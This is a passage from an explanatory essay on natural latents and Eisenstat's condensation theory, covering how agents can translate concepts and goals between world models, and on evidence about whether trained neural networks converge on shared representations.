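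Temperature is one of Wentworth and Lorell's main examples of a well-recorded quantity. In a gas that has settled down, any sizable chunk gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in two distant chunks are almost independent. De Blanc's agent with the temperature goal is therefore in a better position to translate its concept than the ball's owner. The color of a bicycle is also redundant, because many small patches of a picture reveal it. So is anything that stays fixed while everything around it changes, since the states before and after both reveal it.

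Other valued outcomes leave few traces or none. One reader objected that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings come nowhere near determining. The happiness of the missing friend in Wentworth's pointers problem is one example. The theorem doesn't guarantee a translation for such a goal, though the goal may still be meaningful and a translation may still exist. The agent has to find it by other means, such as a record of how it built the new model.

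An action can also change a valued outcome without changing its traces, or change the traces without changing the outcome. If someone presses the button on the sealed box after the cameras have taken their pictures, the photographs still match each other, but they show the ball's old color. Similarly, if half of the patients are depressed, a drug that removes all eighteen symptoms without curing depression leaves a full bit of uncertainty about whether any given patient is depressed. So a latent that is redundant while the agent only observes may not be redundant after the agent acts. An agent that plans with a translated goal needs to check the redundancy condition separately for each action, just as a translation between causal models has to work for each intervention.

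### Condensation

Natural latents capture only what all the observables have in common. Suppose there is a third photograph of the ball, and that in the first two a cat may or may not have been sitting behind the ball. Color alone doesn't account for everything the first two photographs have in common, and nobody can tell from the third whether the cat was there. The three photographs therefore have no natural latent, although "color" and "cat" both seem to be good concepts.

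Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) covers such cases by letting each concept apply to some of the observables. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains the theory with the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it is relevant to. For each visitor, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions, and the only aim is to fetch as little text as possible. Writing everything in one notebook means fetching unneeded text for simple questions, and repeating shared material in several notebooks means fetching it more than once for combined questions. The clerk fetches the least text when each piece of shared information has its own notebook, tagged with exactly the questions it is relevant to.

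In the formal theory, the notebooks are latent variables and the questions are given variables. The latents tagged with a given variable must together determine it. The total for a set of questions is the uncertainty, in bits, about the latents that the clerk fetches. A narrowly tagged latent adds only the uncertainty that remains once the broader ones above it are known, since the clerk always fetches those too. The total can never be lower than the joint uncertainty about the answers, and Eisenstat calls a set of latents a *perfect condensation* if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

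*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin toss selects the topic, animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, and "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability. The table shows how many bits it takes to ask about different words.

| How the information is filed | One word | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
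|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic tagged with words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic tagged with all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last row is the minimum for every question and the only row that treats the topic as a concept about all three words.

*A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives two conditions for a perfect condensation to exist. First, each given variable must by itself determine every latent tagged with it, which is a form of redundancy. Second, the latents must depend on one another only through the broader latents above them, which serves as mediation. "Color" tagged with all three photographs and "cat" tagged with the first two meet these conditions if each speck of dust also has its own latent. A natural latent is the special case with a single shared concept, tagged with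 every given variable.

Wentworth and Lorell place a strict requirement on Alice's latent but let Bob use any latent that satisfies mediation, however badly organized. Eisenstat requires both agents to organize their information well, but guarantees translation for a whole system of concepts. If two agents both have perfect condensations of the same variables, each agent's latents are functions of the other agent's latents with the same tags and the other agent's broader latents above those.

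That last clause allows a familiar recoding. Instead of "cat", Bob could tag the first two photographs with "there is a cat if and only if the ball is red". Since the color is already recorded above it, this tag takes up exactly as much space as "cat", so Bob's condensation is perfect too. Alice's "cat" is a function of this concept and the color together, but not of this concept alone. Bob can therefore translate a goal about cats, provided he doesn't look for a single concept of his own that matches "cat".

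Condensation can't create common concepts where the data don't contain any. The two bits that agree with probability 0.8 lead to the same two errors as before. Filing each bit separately uses 0.278 bits too many when someone asks about both, and filing the first bit under both questions uses 0.722 bits too many when someone asks only about the second. Demski notes that some data have no approximately perfect condensation. For example, suppose the lamp and the door each have an even chance, and the third given variable is M, "the lamp is on if and only if the door is open". Any two of the three are independent, so they share no latent that could be read from either one alone. Filing all three separately uses 3 bits, although any two determine the third.

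Demski also objects that the theory counts the effort of fetching information but not of using it, and that the rule of fetching every notebook with a matching tag is artificial. A real agent might store a concept in a less tidy form because that form is quicker to calculate with.

When condensations are only nearly perfect, Eisenstat's more general theorem lets an agent look for each concept in a somewhat larger set of the other agent's latents. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes conditions under which the two agents' concepts should still match almost one for one. These conditions require the concepts to differ clearly in which variables they concern. If they don't, each of one agent's concepts is still determined by a small set of the other's. For example, two agents might summarize a random walk by recording its position at selected times. If they choose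 different times, none of one agent's records matches any single record of the other's, but a few of them together give a good idea of any one of the other's.

Eisenstat wants less artificial examples but doubts that pictures of ordinary scenes will meet the strict conditions. For example, a tree and one of its branches may be too close in scale, because an observer needs to see the branch to know the shape of the tree. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) shows that a retrieval cost close to the minimum implies the conditions on reading off latents and on how latents depend on each other, but the converse requires a stronger version of the condition on reading off latents.

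### Whether trained networks share concepts

These theorems don't establish how often natural latents exist in the world. Wentworth and Lorell think that many minds will use them where they exist. A natural latent is the least that an agent has to remember about one observable to predict another, which suits an agent with limited memory. It is also the most that an agent can learn without relying on any particular observable, which suits an agent whose sensors sometimes fail. As evidence that concepts converge, they mention that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so a baby must do most of the work of finding possible meanings before hearing the word.

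They also cite evidence from artificial neural networks, in which researchers have found what look like human concepts. Researchers have also successfully combined parts of different networks. A network represents each picture or text as a list of numbers. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues proposed that these representations become more alike as networks grow, even between networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text, because they are all approaching the same statistical model of reality.

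Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons unrelated to reality that larger networks can also look more alike. Some measures of similarity compare the overall arrangement of the items and give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the length of the lists of numbers representing the items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers that could match by chance, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304.

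To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items so that a picture no longer goes with its own caption, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They count only the similarity that exceeds what the shuffled data produce. After this correction, most of the convergence in overall arrangement disappears. The representations still match in which items are nearest neighbors, but not in how far apart those items are. Chance has little effect on the neighbor comparison. With 1,000 items, two unrelated representations share about 1 per cent of each item's 10 nearest neighbors.

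*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks measures of agreement by strength. It places the convergence that Huh and colleagues claim at the top and the evidence for it, shared neighbors, near the bottom. This gap matters for translating a goal because two networks could agree on the nearest neighbors of every picture of a dog or a wolf and still draw the line between dogs and wolves in different places. Shared neighbors make a translation more plausible, but they don't show that one network's concept is a function of the other's.

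Researchers have only begun to prepare a different test, based on condensation. Kirchner compared ways of extracting concepts from small networks, including the language model GPT-2, by how efficiently information could be retrieved. The sparse autoencoder, which extracts features that are active only occasionally, came 86 per cent of the way to the best possible score on artificial data built from seven yes-or-no concepts. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, did better on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. Kirchner stresses that this doesn't test the theorem about agreement. To test the theorem, one could train two autoencoders from different random starting points and check whether they find the same concepts about the same words.

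Even strong agreement between networks would not establish what caused it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the reported similarity may be spurious correlation. It also suggests a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which networks converge on a model of whatever structure generates their observations, but this does not show that there is a single underlying reality. Critics of the stronger reading point out that people produced nearly all of those observations by photographing and writing about subjects that interested them. A network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences may both learn a concept of cars because people photograph cars and write about them. The usual reply is that broader data would produce broader convergence, but people also have to select that data and build the instruments that collect it.

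The theorem assumes shared observables, so it doesn't depend on who is right. But the objection affects where we can expect the theorem to apply. Two networks that learn from the same human records are likely to make similar predictions about the same observables, divided up in the same way. Their agreement is some reason to expect that people could translate those networks' concepts. It is much weaker evidence that people could translate the concepts of an agent that learned from other instruments, at another scale, or about things nobody thought worth recording.
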